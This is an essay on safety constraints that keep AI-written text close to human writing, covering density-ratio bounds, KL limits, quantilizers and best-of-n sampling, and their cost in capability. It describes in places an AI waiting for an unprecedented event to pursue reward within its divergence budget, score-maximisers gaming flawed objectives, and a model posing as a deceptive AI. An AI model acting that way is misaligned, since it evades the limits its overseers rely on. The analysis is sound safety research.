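# How Keeping AI Text Close to Human Text Limits What AI Can Achieve

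## What it means to keep AI text close to human text

One proposal for making AI-written text safe is to limit how far it may depart from what people would have written. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes by drawing at random from a probability distribution over possible texts. Human writing can be described in the same way, because if many people were asked the same question, some fraction of them would give any particular answer. Under this proposal, the AI may not produce any text much more often than people would. The rule is indirect, since it doesn't mention harm or truth, and the problems with more direct rules help show its appeal.

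### Why text resists a direct guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot show an AI system to be safe. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day. They compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want a numerical estimate of safety for AI, supported by an argument, and propose a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a proof, or at least an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

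The world model for an electrical grid is mostly physics and engineering, but a world model for text has to model readers, because the effect of a piece of advice depends on what the person reading it believes and wants. Dalrymple and colleagues call it "dubious" to presuppose a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they add that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. The specification is no easier to write. They ask how one would formalise the rule that a chatbot never gives "harmful" advice, when the harm may depend on many facts about the world. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, says that a world model meant to prevent the unforeseen consequences of AI must also cover social and mental life, because those consequences fall on the social world as much as on the physical one.

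One way to handle ignorance is to assume the worst. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that includes a set of possible behaviours for each person, so that the system must pass verification under all of them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the position paper, gives a case where this kind of caution might work. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it only has to cover finite lists of proteins.

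There is no such list for readers. A set of behaviours wide enough to cover every real reader probably includes someone who does something terrible after reading almost anything, so a verifier using that set would reject almost everything. One commenter on the reply asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The reply's author does not claim to have a method for chatbots, writing that "natural language is such an open domain that formally specifying safety seems intractable".

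*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more statistical approach. The system would hold many theories of the world, weigh each by how well it fits the data, and judge a proposed output by a theory that is still plausible but predicts a lot of harm. Developers could use this system without writing down a definition of harm, but they would need a source of data that carries information about harm, which the paper leaves to future work.

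Comparing AI text with human writing avoids the problem of predicting how the text will affect its readers. We can instead estimate, as a number, how often people would have written it.

### How a text gets a probability

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt (the text it is responding to) and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

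Suppose someone asks an engineer for a one-line verdict on a bridge, and a model of engineers' writing gives probability 0.5 to "The" as the opening token, 0.8 to "bridge" after it, 0.5 to "is", 0.2 to "safe" and 0.5 to a full stop. The five-token text "The bridge is safe." then has probability

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02,

or one in fifty. (Strictly there is one more factor, for stopping there, which the example takes to be 1.) Longer texts have absurdly small probabilities. Five hundred tokens at 0.5 each come to 2 to the power −500. That is no obstacle, because the comparison uses only the ratio between two such numbers, and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be 3 or 3 billion like any other.

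The *reference distribution* gives the probability that a person from a chosen group would write each possible text in a given situation. The group could be the general public, for example, or structural engineers with twenty years' experience. In practice, a developer has to use a model's estimate of these probabilities.

### The density-ratio bound, and what it does to harm

Write p(y | x) for the reference probability of text y in situation x, and q(y | x) for the AI's probability of the same text in the same situation. The *density-ratio bound* is the rule

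q(y | x) ≤ C · p(y | x), for every text y.

With C = 1, the AI has to match the human distribution exactly, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. With C = 10, it can write "The bridge is safe." at most 20% of the time, since the engineers write it 2% of the time. The *ratio budget* is the base-2 logarithm of C, measured in bits, so C = 1,024 gives a budget of 10 bits.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, set out a rule of this form to limit the copying of copyrighted work. Their reference is a model that never had access to a particular copyrighted work. An AI whose probabilities stay within a few bits of that model's will seldom reproduce the work, except where the reference model would have produced it by accident. Developers can also enforce such a rule on a working system. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*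 (2025) describes a procedure that draws a candidate answer from a language model, computes its probability under that model and under a separate guide model, and discards the answer if the first probability exceeds a set multiple of the second. The multiple grows with the length of the answer.

The safety guarantee takes one line. Let H be the set of texts that would do harm in situation x, and let h be their total probability under the reference. Then

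q(H | x) = Σ q(y | x) ≤ Σ C · p(y | x) = C · h,

where both sums run over the texts in H. If people would write something harmful with probability h, the AI does so with probability at most C times h. Vyas and colleagues prove the same inequality for copied text, and the argument works for any set of texts whatever.

That generality makes the rule attractive. If there is reason to believe that h is small, nobody has to list the members of H or define harm formally. There is also no need to model the reader, because the same words have roughly the same effect on the same reader whoever wrote them (see below). A text that belongs in H when a person writes it therefore also belongs there when the AI writes it.

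With a ratio budget of 10 bits (C = 1,024), if one human answer in a million would do serious harm, then at most about one AI answer in a thousand will. If the human rate is one in a billion, the AI's rate is at most about one in a million. But if the human rate is one in 500, the upper bound on the AI's rate is 2.05, which excludes nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The guarantee is therefore strong only when the human rate h is far below 1/C.

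These are worst cases. An AI cannot write every text C times as often as people do, because its probabilities have to sum to one. It reaches C · h only if it writes every harmful text at that limit. *SPoRt* (2025), which applies a similar ratio limit to agents that learn by trial and error, also calls its bound conservative, because the calculation includes probability that does not exist. Because the inequality allows for the worst case, it holds even for a system that somebody trained to do damage.

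An older design for AI agents, the quantilizer, has the same property. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions people might take. According to *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the idea, the expected harm of picking from the top 10% is at most ten times that of picking from the full range of those actions.

### Weaker ways of being close

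Most language-model training that limits departure from a reference does not use the density-ratio bound. It uses *KL divergence*, the average, over the AI's own outputs, of the logarithm of the same ratio:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) · log₂ [ q(y | x) / p(y | x) ].

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, wrote that developers of all the leading language models of the time trained them by reward while penalising KL divergence from a model that only predicts text. KL divergence is an average of log density ratios, so a system that obeys a density-ratio bound of C has a KL divergence of at most log₂ C. But a system with a small KL divergence can still have a very large density ratio for some texts.

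An AI could behave exactly like the reference 99% of the time and, in the remaining 1%, write one particular harmful text that people would write about once in a billion times. It would write that text about ten million times as often as people do, yet its KL divergence would be only about 0.22 bits, which looks like almost perfect imitation. A density-ratio bound with a 10-bit budget would limit that text's probability to about one in a million.

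Vyas and colleagues show that if the logarithm of the ratio stays within a fraction ε of its average, except on outputs with total probability δ, then a KL limit of k bits keeps the probability of harm below 2^((1+ε)k) · h + δ. In the example, the harmful outputs are all among those exceptions. So a KL limit protects against rare disasters only when someone can also show that the ratio seldom strays from its average, which is hard to show for a system under pressure to find exceptions.

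KL divergence still does better than some familiar measures, such as total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. In the example, that distance is 1%, and it would be 1% even if no human would ever write the harmful text. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any text that no human would ever write, as Cohen and colleagues point out.

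A looser rule would keep only that last feature, forbidding the AI from writing what people would never write. This amounts to letting C grow without limit. It doesn't protect against harmful text that people occasionally write. If one person in a million would answer a question with working instructions for a poison, the rule would let the AI answer that way every time. In practice, the rule would also forbid nothing if an ordinary language model were used to define what people would write, because such a model gives every possible token some positive probability.

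Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter reading, in which the AI avoids whatever the humans *might* never do. They consider every model of the humans that is plausible given the data, and give each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. One plausible model is therefore enough to rule an action out. They then apply a KL limit to the result. They say it is an open question how to compute this for a real language model.

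### What the harm bound assumes

The inequality itself is beyond dispute, being a sum of smaller inequalities. Everything contestable is in the premises.

The reference has to be safe enough in the situation at hand. People write threats, frauds and bad medical advice, and h varies by prompt. Vyas and colleagues discuss the prompt "print the following text", followed by copyrighted text. Their safe model would comply, so the bound permits the AI to comply too. They consider this reasonable for copyright, where the person who typed the prompt is at fault, but it is less reassuring for dangerous instructions.

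*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy the copyright bound and still enable users to reproduce training text word for word, because the bound offers no protection across many prompts or against a single prompt built from the ideas in the protected work. The claim that h is tiny therefore depends on which prompts users are expected to send, and someone who chooses prompts deliberately can make it false.

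Keeping AI text close to human text also requires knowing the reference distribution, p. No developer has asked a million engineers the same question, so p comes from a trained model. Cohen and colleagues show that an AI's KL divergence from such a model can be arbitrarily small while its KL divergence from the people the model imitates is infinite.

The most easily overlooked premise is that human text written "in the same situation" has the same effects. Readers may trust a machine's verdict more or less than a stranger's, but the larger problem is that the AI may have information the reference model lacks. Suppose engineers who have inspected a bridge close to collapse write "The bridge is safe." only once in 10,000 such cases. A reference model that sees only the question can't distinguish sound bridges from failing ones, so it gives the sentence its overall probability of 2%. If an AI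 connected to strain gauges on the bridge writes the sentence every time the gauges show a failure, it does so with 50 times the reference model's probability, which any budget of 6 bits or more allows, but 10,000 times the probability for engineers who had seen the same readings.

The words are ordinary, and the harm comes from writing them when they are false. So the x in p(y | x) must include everything relevant that the AI can access, and the chosen humans must be people who would have known how to interpret it. These requirements may be easy to meet for a chatbot that works only from the user's message, but they are hard to meet for a system with private data and long records of earlier work.

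If all of these premises hold, the harm bound applies to any set of texts that people would rarely write, because its proof doesn't depend on the texts in H being harmful. People also rarely write a correct proof of an open conjecture or a design for a drug that works, so the rule could also exclude useful text like this.

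## Why a limit on harm is also a limit on achievement

To see how much useful text the rule excludes, let S be the set of texts that would succeed at some task in situation x, such as every correct proof of a conjecture. Write p(S) for the total probability of those texts under the reference distribution, and q(S) for their total probability under the AI. By the same proof as the harm bound,

q(S) ≤ C · p(S).

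An AI that obeys the density-ratio bound can succeed at a task at most C times as often as the people it is compared with. This limit is the *capability ceiling* for the task. If p(S) is the probability that a person succeeds and C · p(S) is more than 1, there is no ceiling. With a ratio budget of 10 bits, C is about 1,000, so an AI could always succeed at a task that one person in 500 gets right. If one person in a billion gets it right, the AI will succeed at most about once in a million attempts.

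The ceiling doesn't depend on how the AI works. A larger model or a month of computing before each answer may help the AI recognise which texts belong to S, but it can't write those texts more than C times as often as people do. If the AI recognises all of them, it can reach the ceiling by writing each one C times as often as people would. The ceiling applies only to what a text achieves, so the AI may still write in seconds what takes a person a month.

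S has to include texts that succeed indirectly. If someone asks for the factors of a large number, both the factors and a working program that finds them count as successes. Almost nobody could guess the factors, but many people could write the program, so p(S) may be much larger than it first appears. The same goes for H, the set of harmful texts, which includes programs that do damage when the reader runs them.

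### The exchange rate

Suppose a developer wants the AI to succeed with probability s. The ceiling then requires C to be at least s / p(S). The harm bound is C · p(H), so the developer's guarantee against harm can be no better than

s · p(H) / p(S).

The limit on achievement therefore depends on how much more often people succeed at the task than do harm while attempting it. In the following two cases, people write something seriously harmful once in 100 million attempts, so p(H) = 10^−8.

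Suppose one person in 1,000 succeeds at an ordinary but difficult task, and the developer wants the AI to succeed 90% of the time. This requires C = 0.9 / 10^−3 = 900, a budget of 9.8 bits. The probability of harm is then at most 900 × 10^−8, or 9 in a million, which most developers would be happy with.

A superhuman task might have p(S) = 10^−12, meaning that if everyone alive made about 120 attempts, we would expect roughly one success. To succeed half the time, the AI needs C = 0.5 / 10^−12 = 5 × 10^11, a budget of 38.9 bits. The harm bound becomes 5 × 10^11 × 10^−8 = 5,000, which is *vacuous*, meaning it excludes nothing. The AI could succeed half the time and do serious harm the other half without breaking the rule.

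The table shows what several values of C allow when p(H) = 10^−8.

| C | Ratio budget | Harm at most | Success at most, if p(S) = 10^−3 | Success at most, if p(S) = 10^−6 | Success at most, if p(S) = 10^−12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 9.8 bits | 9 in a million | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 9 × 10^−10 |
| 10^5 | 16.6 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 10^−7 |
| 10^8 | 26.6 bits | no limit | 1 | 1 | 10^−4 |
| 5 × 10^11 | 38.9 bits | no limit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

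At C = 10^8, the harm bound no longer limits harm, yet the AI can still succeed at the superhuman task at most once in 10,000 attempts. No choice of C gives both a useful guarantee and regular success, because people do harm 10,000 times as often as they succeed at that task.

A system with C = 5 × 10^11 isn't necessarily dangerous. It might write correct proofs half the time and harmless nonsense otherwise. But the density-ratio bound would give no reason to believe this, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere.

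### The same two cases under a KL limit

A KL limit looks cheaper. The smallest KL divergence that raises the probability of a set from p to s is

s · log(s/p) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

For the superhuman task, the KL divergence is 18.9 bits, or 13.1 nats (the same quantity with natural logarithms). This is about half the ratio budget the task needs, because KL divergence is an average. Half the time the AI writes a text with a log ratio of 38.9 bits, and half the time it writes one with a log ratio of −1 bit.

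But a KL limit of 18.9 bits, just loose enough for an AI to succeed at the superhuman task half the time, would also let a different AI do serious harm about three-quarters of the time. Setting p = 10^−8 in the formula and solving for s gives about 0.74.

The ordinary task is more worrying, because a limit on KL divergence allows far more harm there than the density-ratio bound did. Succeeding 90% of the time requires a KL divergence of 8.5 bits, and a system allowed that much divergence could do harm about 36% of the time, compared with 9 times in a million under the density-ratio bound.

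Along with a KL limit, Vyas and colleagues require the log ratio to stay near its average. This extra condition doesn't help with the superhuman task, because an AI that succeeds half the time can't meet it. Its log ratio is 38.9 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, so it is never near the average of 18.9.

All these figures use the probability that real people would write each text. A model of those people may assign much higher probabilities to behaviour they would never show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an AI close to a reference rules out the best-scoring behaviour. They also prove that behaviour that scores nearly as well can fit within a small KL budget if the reference is an ideal predictor that learned from watching people.

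The predictor gives weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more weight to shorter programs. Any hypothesis about how people behave can be altered to predict that, after some event that has never happened before, they will do whatever earns a near-maximal reward. If this change adds Δ bits of code, a small number, the altered hypothesis starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The two make identical predictions until the event happens, so earlier observations can't separate them. The predictor therefore gives reward-seeking after the event a probability of at least roughly 2^−Δ. An AI can wait for the event and then pursue the reward while diverging from the predictor by only about Δ bits, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way.

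More training data hardly helps. With more data, the simplest unprecedented events will already have happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The argument limits the ratio for each course of action as well as the average ratio, so a density-ratio bound of about Δ bits would allow the same behaviour.

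The theorem is about an idealised predictor that nobody can build, but it shows that the ceiling on achievement can be much higher than human behaviour would suggest, and that the limit on harm rises with it.

### The quantilizer

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer for developers who can score an AI's outputs but don't entirely trust the score. The quantilizer ranks the possible texts by score and takes them from the top until their total reference probability, which is how likely people are to write them, reaches a chosen fraction, such as 10%. It then picks one of these texts at random, in proportion to its reference probability. If the last text takes the total past the fraction, only the part of its probability needed to reach the fraction counts.

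Suppose a city asks for a plan to reduce the cost of maintaining a bridge, and the score is the money saved. The first row below shows the probability that people would suggest each of four plans. The best-scoring plan is to stop inspecting the bridge, which is a terrible idea that the score doesn't penalise.

| System | Stop inspections (saves $100,000) | Seal the joints (saves $60,000) | Buy cheaper paint (saves $20,000) | Change nothing (saves $0) |
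|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1% | 4.9% | 25% | 70% |
| Quantilizer, best 10% | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0% |
| Quantilizer, best 1% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Quantilizer, best 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The quantilizer that draws from the best 10% is ten times as likely as people are to recommend sealing the joints, and also ten times as likely to recommend ending inspections. In general, a quantilizer that draws from the best 1/C of the reference is at most C times as likely as people are to write any given text, so it obeys the density-ratio bound.

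Taylor proved that no other system obeying the bound gets a higher average score. The proof starts with a developer who doesn't know how much harm each text would do. Let c(y) ≥ 0 be the harm from text y. The developer knows only that the average harm is tolerable when people write the texts, and so wants the AI's average harm to be at most C times the human average, whatever the values of c(y).

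This requirement is equivalent to the density-ratio bound. If the AI obeys the bound, its average cost is at most C times the human average, by the same addition as before. If it breaks the bound for even one text y*, some assignment of costs breaks the requirement. Let y* have a cost of 1/p(y*) and every other text a cost of 0. The human average is then 1, while the AI's average is q(y*)/p(y*), which is more than C.

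The highest average score that the bound allows comes from giving the best-scoring text as much probability as possible, C · p(y), then doing the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The chosen texts then have a total reference probability of 1/C, so the result is the quantilizer that draws from the best 1/C of the reference distribution. Any other way of assigning probability within the bound gives some text less than the bound allows while giving probability to a worse one, so moving probability from the worse text to the better one would raise the average score.

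If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this quantilizer succeeds with probability C · p(S), which equals the capability ceiling. No design can exceed that ceiling without breaking the rule.

C = 10 gives the tenfold limit on expected harm for a quantilizer that draws from the best 10%. For one that draws from the best 1%, MIRI gives a limit of 100 times. The plan to stop inspections has the highest score, so it reaches both limits in the table.

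MIRI also discusses an AI that only has to find a good enough plan, but finds one by building a second AI that maximises the score. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people would rarely do it. If one person in a billion would respond to the city's request by building such an AI, a quantilizer drawing from the best 1% of responses would do so at most once in ten million tries.

### Drawing many texts and keeping the best

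The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n texts from the reference distribution, scores them and returns the best. It can return a text y only if at least one draw produced it. Each draw produces y with probability p(y), so the probability of returning y is at most n · p(y). Best-of-n therefore obeys the density-ratio bound with C = n, however the texts are scored.

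Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two texts have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

For the best-scoring text, F(y) is 1 and F⁻(y) is 1 − p(y). When n · p(y) is small, the formula gives almost exactly n · p(y), so a rare text with the top score gets nearly the full n-fold increase in probability.

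Best-of-n is a little worse than a true quantilizer. With n = 10, none of the ten draws is among the best 10% of texts in about 35% of cases. In the bridge example, best-of-10 and the quantilizer that draws from the best 10% both recommend ending inspections 1% of the time, but best-of-10 recommends sealing the joints 39% of the time, compared with 49% for the quantilizer.

Researchers often calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues show that this formula gives only an upper limit. If only two outputs are possible and they are equally likely, the formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit, because extra draws make no difference once the better output turns up every time.

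They also show that a text chosen by best-of-n beats a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 99% when n = 99. They conclude that best-of-n can offer very good trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence with n below 1,000.

A high win rate is weak evidence of superhuman work, though, because it only measures how the AI's text compares with a typical human one. If p(S) = 10^−12, best-of-1,000 may beat nearly every human answer, but its chance of success on each attempt is at most one in a billion.

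The number of drafts needed for real success grows quickly as success becomes rarer. Even with a perfect scorer, best-of-n succeeds only if at least one draft does, and the probability of that is 1 − (1 − p(S))^n. To produce one answer to the ordinary task with a 90% chance of success, it needs about 2,300 drafts. This is more than the earlier C = 900 because some batches contain several successes and others contain none. The superhuman task needs about 690 billion drafts for a 50% chance of success.

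Developers can avoid generating n drafts for every answer by training a second model to imitate the choices of best-of-n, so that it writes a good text at the first attempt. Beirami and colleagues mention work that does this. But the second model only approximates best-of-n, so its ratio may exceed n for some texts, and developers would have to check whether it does. It also needs successful drafts to learn from, and at p(S) = 10^−12 there would be practically none.

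### An optimiser that can send only a few bits

Picking one draft out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, because a 10-bit number can identify any of them. The ceiling can also be thought of in bits. A quantilizer that draws from the best 2^−b fraction of the reference does as well, give or take a few bits, as a perfect optimiser that can output only b bits.

The optimiser does about as well as the quantilizer. Suppose the optimiser and its user share a long list of texts drawn from the reference distribution. About one text in every 2^b is in the best 2^−b fraction, so a list several times longer than 2^b almost certainly contains one. The optimiser can tell the user that text's position in the list using a few more than b bits.

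If the reference gives a probability of at least 2^−b to the best text that the optimiser can specify with b bits, then that text and all the better ones together make up at least 2^−b of the reference. A quantilizer that draws from the best 2^−b of the reference will therefore always pick a text at least as good.

The assumption about the reference is reasonable if it gives short texts more probability and a short program can replace its long output. It is doubtful for human writing. For example, people would almost never type most strings of eight random letters, so an optimiser that could send any such string might do better than the quantilizer.

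Eight freely chosen letters carry about 38 bits, which is close to the budget for the superhuman task. Limiting an AI to a few bits of output is an old safety idea, but someone who finds it inadequate need not reject quantilizers too, because the two are alike only in what they achieve. An optimiser choosing from a fixed list can pick the same harmful text every time, even if people would write it once in a trillion times. A quantilizer's harm guarantee depends on picking at random among many texts.

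### Do power and danger rise together?

Jermyn (2022) makes the most direct criticism in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, where the reference is a language model trained on human text. A single sample from this model is no more powerful than a random good person. Taking over the world and solving problems in quantum chemistry are both improbable under the reference, so a single sample is very unlikely to do either. Selecting harder makes both more likely. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

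The ceiling inequality supports part of this, because the same factor multiplies the permitted rates of success and harm. But actual harm need not increase. If the plan to stop inspections had the lowest score in the bridge example, a quantilizer drawing from the best 10% would never select it. Danger rises with power only if harmful texts tend to have high scores.

Jermyn gives a reason to expect high scores and harm to occur together. A language model asked for the work of an extremely capable biologist may write as someone more capable than any living scientist, whose inventions could have serious unintended effects. Harder selection makes the model more likely to write as something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. In these cases the same ability produces both the high score and the harm. The inequality doesn't determine whether this happens often,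 which is an empirical question.

Developers can also increase the model's power through the prompt, such as by asking for the work of an "extremely capable person". The density-ratio bound compares the AI with the reference in the same situation, so this doesn't count as a departure. Ryan Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, argues that it should. If we compare a language model's text with human writing in general, the prompt has already selected a tiny fraction of that writing, as small as the probability that a person would have written the prompt. The remaining guarantee is very weak, and a developer can restore its strength only by showing that people are safe in the situation the prompt describes.

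One commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers were never meant to be safer than the language model they draw from, only safer than systems that maximise a score without any reference model. In the bridge example, a maximiser recommends ending inspections every time, while the quantilizer that draws from the best 10% does so 1% of the time. The commenter claimed this advantage only where the reference model is safe and the task needs little selection, and thought an unsafe reference model was a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off.

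I think both sides are right about different tasks. If people succeed often enough, sampling from the reference is safer than quantilizing. If people succeed much less often than they do harm, a quantilizer selective enough to be useful has no guarantee, and its advantage over a maximiser is hard to show. Quantilizers are most useful when success is uncommon but still far more common than harm.

Another commenter suggested raising the reference gradually by adding the AI's best outputs to its training data, so that the standard for a fairly good biologist rises over time. Jermyn still worried that a series of small steps could lead from an average person to a dangerous system. For example, if each of ten rounds makes the same texts ten times as likely, those texts can end up 10^10 times as likely as they were in human writing, even though every round stays within a limit of C = 10.

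### When quantilizing beats imitation and full optimisation

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), the AI's real performance is the sum of a known score and a hidden part that the designer left out. The hidden part can be good or bad, and the designer knows only that its average is no worse than −k when people do the task. Carey finds that the strategy with the best guaranteed performance depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

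Quantilizing has the best guarantee if the hidden part can be arbitrarily bad but never better than some amount c. With a suitable choice of C, the quantilizer that draws from the best 1/C achieves at least

average score − C · k − (C − 1) · c.

In the bridge example, suppose that ending inspections causes an average loss of $1,000,000 and the other plans have no hidden effects. People recommend ending inspections 0.1% of the time, so k = $1,000, and c = 0. Imitating people saves $8,040 on average before the hidden loss and $7,040 after it. The quantilizer that draws from the best 10% saves $40,400 before the hidden loss and $30,400 after it. Drawing from the best 1% gives a net loss of $36,000, and maximising the score gives a net loss of $900,000.

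Under Carey's formula, a quantilizer beats imitation only if selection raises the average score by more than (C − 1) · (k + c). If the score hardly distinguishes good texts from ordinary ones, no amount of selection is worthwhile.

The c in the formula accounts for hidden benefits. People's ordinary actions may do a lot of unnoticed harm and a lot of unnoticed good, which nearly cancel out. A quantilizer might multiply the harm and lose the good. MIRI reports that Taylor's paper found the same weakness, with quantilizers doing badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. It also found that they do badly in repeated games.

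Carey proves that if hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either a maximiser or an imitator has the best guarantee, rather than a quantilizer. The maximiser can lose at most a fixed amount compared with its score, and the imitator loses at most k on average.

If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other AI writes some text more often than people do and some less often. The text it writes more often could be terrible and the text it writes less often could be wonderful, in amounts that cancel out for people but not for the AI.

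Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning. The third was a pinball game where players could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring recordings of people doing each task.

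Systems trained to maximise the score exploited its flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the real objective. A quantilizer that learned from the best 1% of recordings also clearly beat imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball. The pinball result is surprising because pinball was the only one of the three tasks where the theory gave quantilizing a guarantee.

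Carey points out that the quantilizers learned from only a sample of human behaviour and could only approximate the ideal distribution. The pinball sample had only 380 recorded games, so the best 10% was 38 games. The theory also treats a player's behaviour over a whole game as a single choice, whereas the trained players learned to imitate people one move at a time.

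## How the limit behaves over long texts and many uses

How strict a density-ratio bound is depends on how much text it treats as one output, because a series of common token choices can produce a text that nobody has written, just as a series of common moves can produce a chess game that nobody has played. A *whole-output bound* applies the limit to a complete text, and a *per-token bound* applies it to each token, given the prompt and the tokens already written.

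### A small allowance for each token

A per-token bound of 0.1 bits looks very strict. No token can be more than 2^0.1 = 1.07 times as likely as it would be in human writing, so a word that people would choose 50% of the time can rise only to 53.6%. But these small factors multiply from token to token. Over 2,000 tokens, or about three pages, the ratio for the whole text can reach

2^(0.1 × 2,000) = 2^200,

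which is about 10^60.

Suppose again that people write something seriously harmful once in 100 million attempts. After 266 tokens, the ratio passes 10^8 and the harm bound no longer excludes anything. Succeeding half the time at the superhuman task with p(S) = 10^−12 takes 38.9 bits, a total reached after 389 tokens. To keep 2,000 tokens within a total of 10 bits, a developer could allow only 0.005 bits per token, which lets any token's probability rise by at most about 0.35%.

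*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a way to reduce copying by keeping a language model near a safer one. The developer chooses an allotment of k bits per step, and the paper states that the budget for the whole text is k times the maximum number of steps. Another version of the method works in bytes, each roughly one letter of English, instead of tokens. If a token averages four bytes, 0.1 bits per byte comes to 800 bits over the same three pages. A limit per step is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the step and the length of the text.

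How much of the total an AI can use depends on whether unused allowance carries over. Suppose a proof depends on 40 one-token choices, and people get each one right half the time, so they get all 40 right with probability 2^−40, or about 10^−12. If every token has its own limit of 0.1 bits, the AI gains 4 bits over the 40 choices, which raises its success rate to only about 1.5 × 10^−11. If it can use the 200 bits wherever it likes, it can get all 40 choices right every time. *Anchored Decoding* lets unused allowance move from one step to another, within limits that the developer sets.

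### A small allowance for the whole text

A whole-output bound of C = 100 allows 6.6 bits however long the text is. Its flaw is that it applies to exact wording, so harmless differences in style use up those bits just as differences in content do. Suppose people put a comma before the "and" in a list half the time, and the AI always does. If the reference model gives the comma a 50% chance in each list, independently of the others, each comma uses 1 bit. After seven lists the ratio is 128, which exceeds the limit of 100 even if nothing else in the text is unusual.

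Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) discuss such punctuation habits in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* and point out that a good language model tends to continue whatever convention a text has adopted. If the reference gives the first comma a probability of 0.5 and each later one 0.98, ten lists add about 1.3 bits instead of 10. But a text also has other conventions, such as its spelling, its usual paragraph length and how it greets the reader, and each of these adds to the total at least once.

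Differences in style use up part of the allowed difference from human text, leaving less for content. Suppose an AI always writes in a house style that one human text in 32 matches, and the style is unrelated to success. The limit originally let the AI succeed at up to 100 times the human rate, but the house style reduces that factor to about 3. For a task at which one person in 1,000 succeeds, the capability ceiling falls from 10% to 0.3%.

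A quantilizer mostly avoids this problem, because it keeps the human mixture of styles unless one style scores better than the others. Developers face the problem when they start with a separately trained model and discard any output that is too improbable under the reference.

Consensus sampling, the method that Kalai and colleagues propose, shows how this can lead to refusals. It picks one of several models at random, draws a text from it, and checks the text's probability under all of the models. The more closely the models agree on that probability, the more likely the method is to accept the text. If it accepts nothing in R tries, it gives no answer. The probability of harm is at most R times the average probability of harm for the s safest models, where s is the number of models that the developer believes are safe.

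The refusal rate depends on the safe models' *overlap*, which is the lowest probability any of them gives each possible text, summed over all texts. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the refusal rate after R tries is at most 0.9^R, so 22 tries keep it below 10%.

Overlap can shrink exponentially as texts get longer. Suppose one safe model chooses equally between two punctuation marks and the other picks one of them 60% of the time. Their overlap on a single choice is 0.9, but over 1,000 independent choices it is at most 0.6%. The sampler may then need about 770 tries to keep refusals below 10%, and the limit on harm rises from 22 to 770 times the safe models' rate. Kalai and colleagues report that Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained by the same method.

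A developer can add L bits of slack, which makes refusals much rarer but weakens the guarantee by a factor of 2^L. The developer cannot reserve those bits for punctuation, so a harmful text can use them too.

Whole-output bounds work better for short, tightly specified answers. Two models that both answer "yes" have produced the same text, and a chemical formula leaves little room for style. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest that large models could supply short hints to a small trusted model, which would write the full text in its own style.

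### Letting the allowance grow with length

*Length normalization* is an attempt to avoid both faults. The procedure in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* accepts a draft y of N tokens if

log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN,

where L is the capable model, G is a guide model trained only on the permitted subject, and k is the allowance per token. With up to T drafts, the probability that the system returns y is at most

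2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The factor T plays the same part as n in best-of-n sampling.

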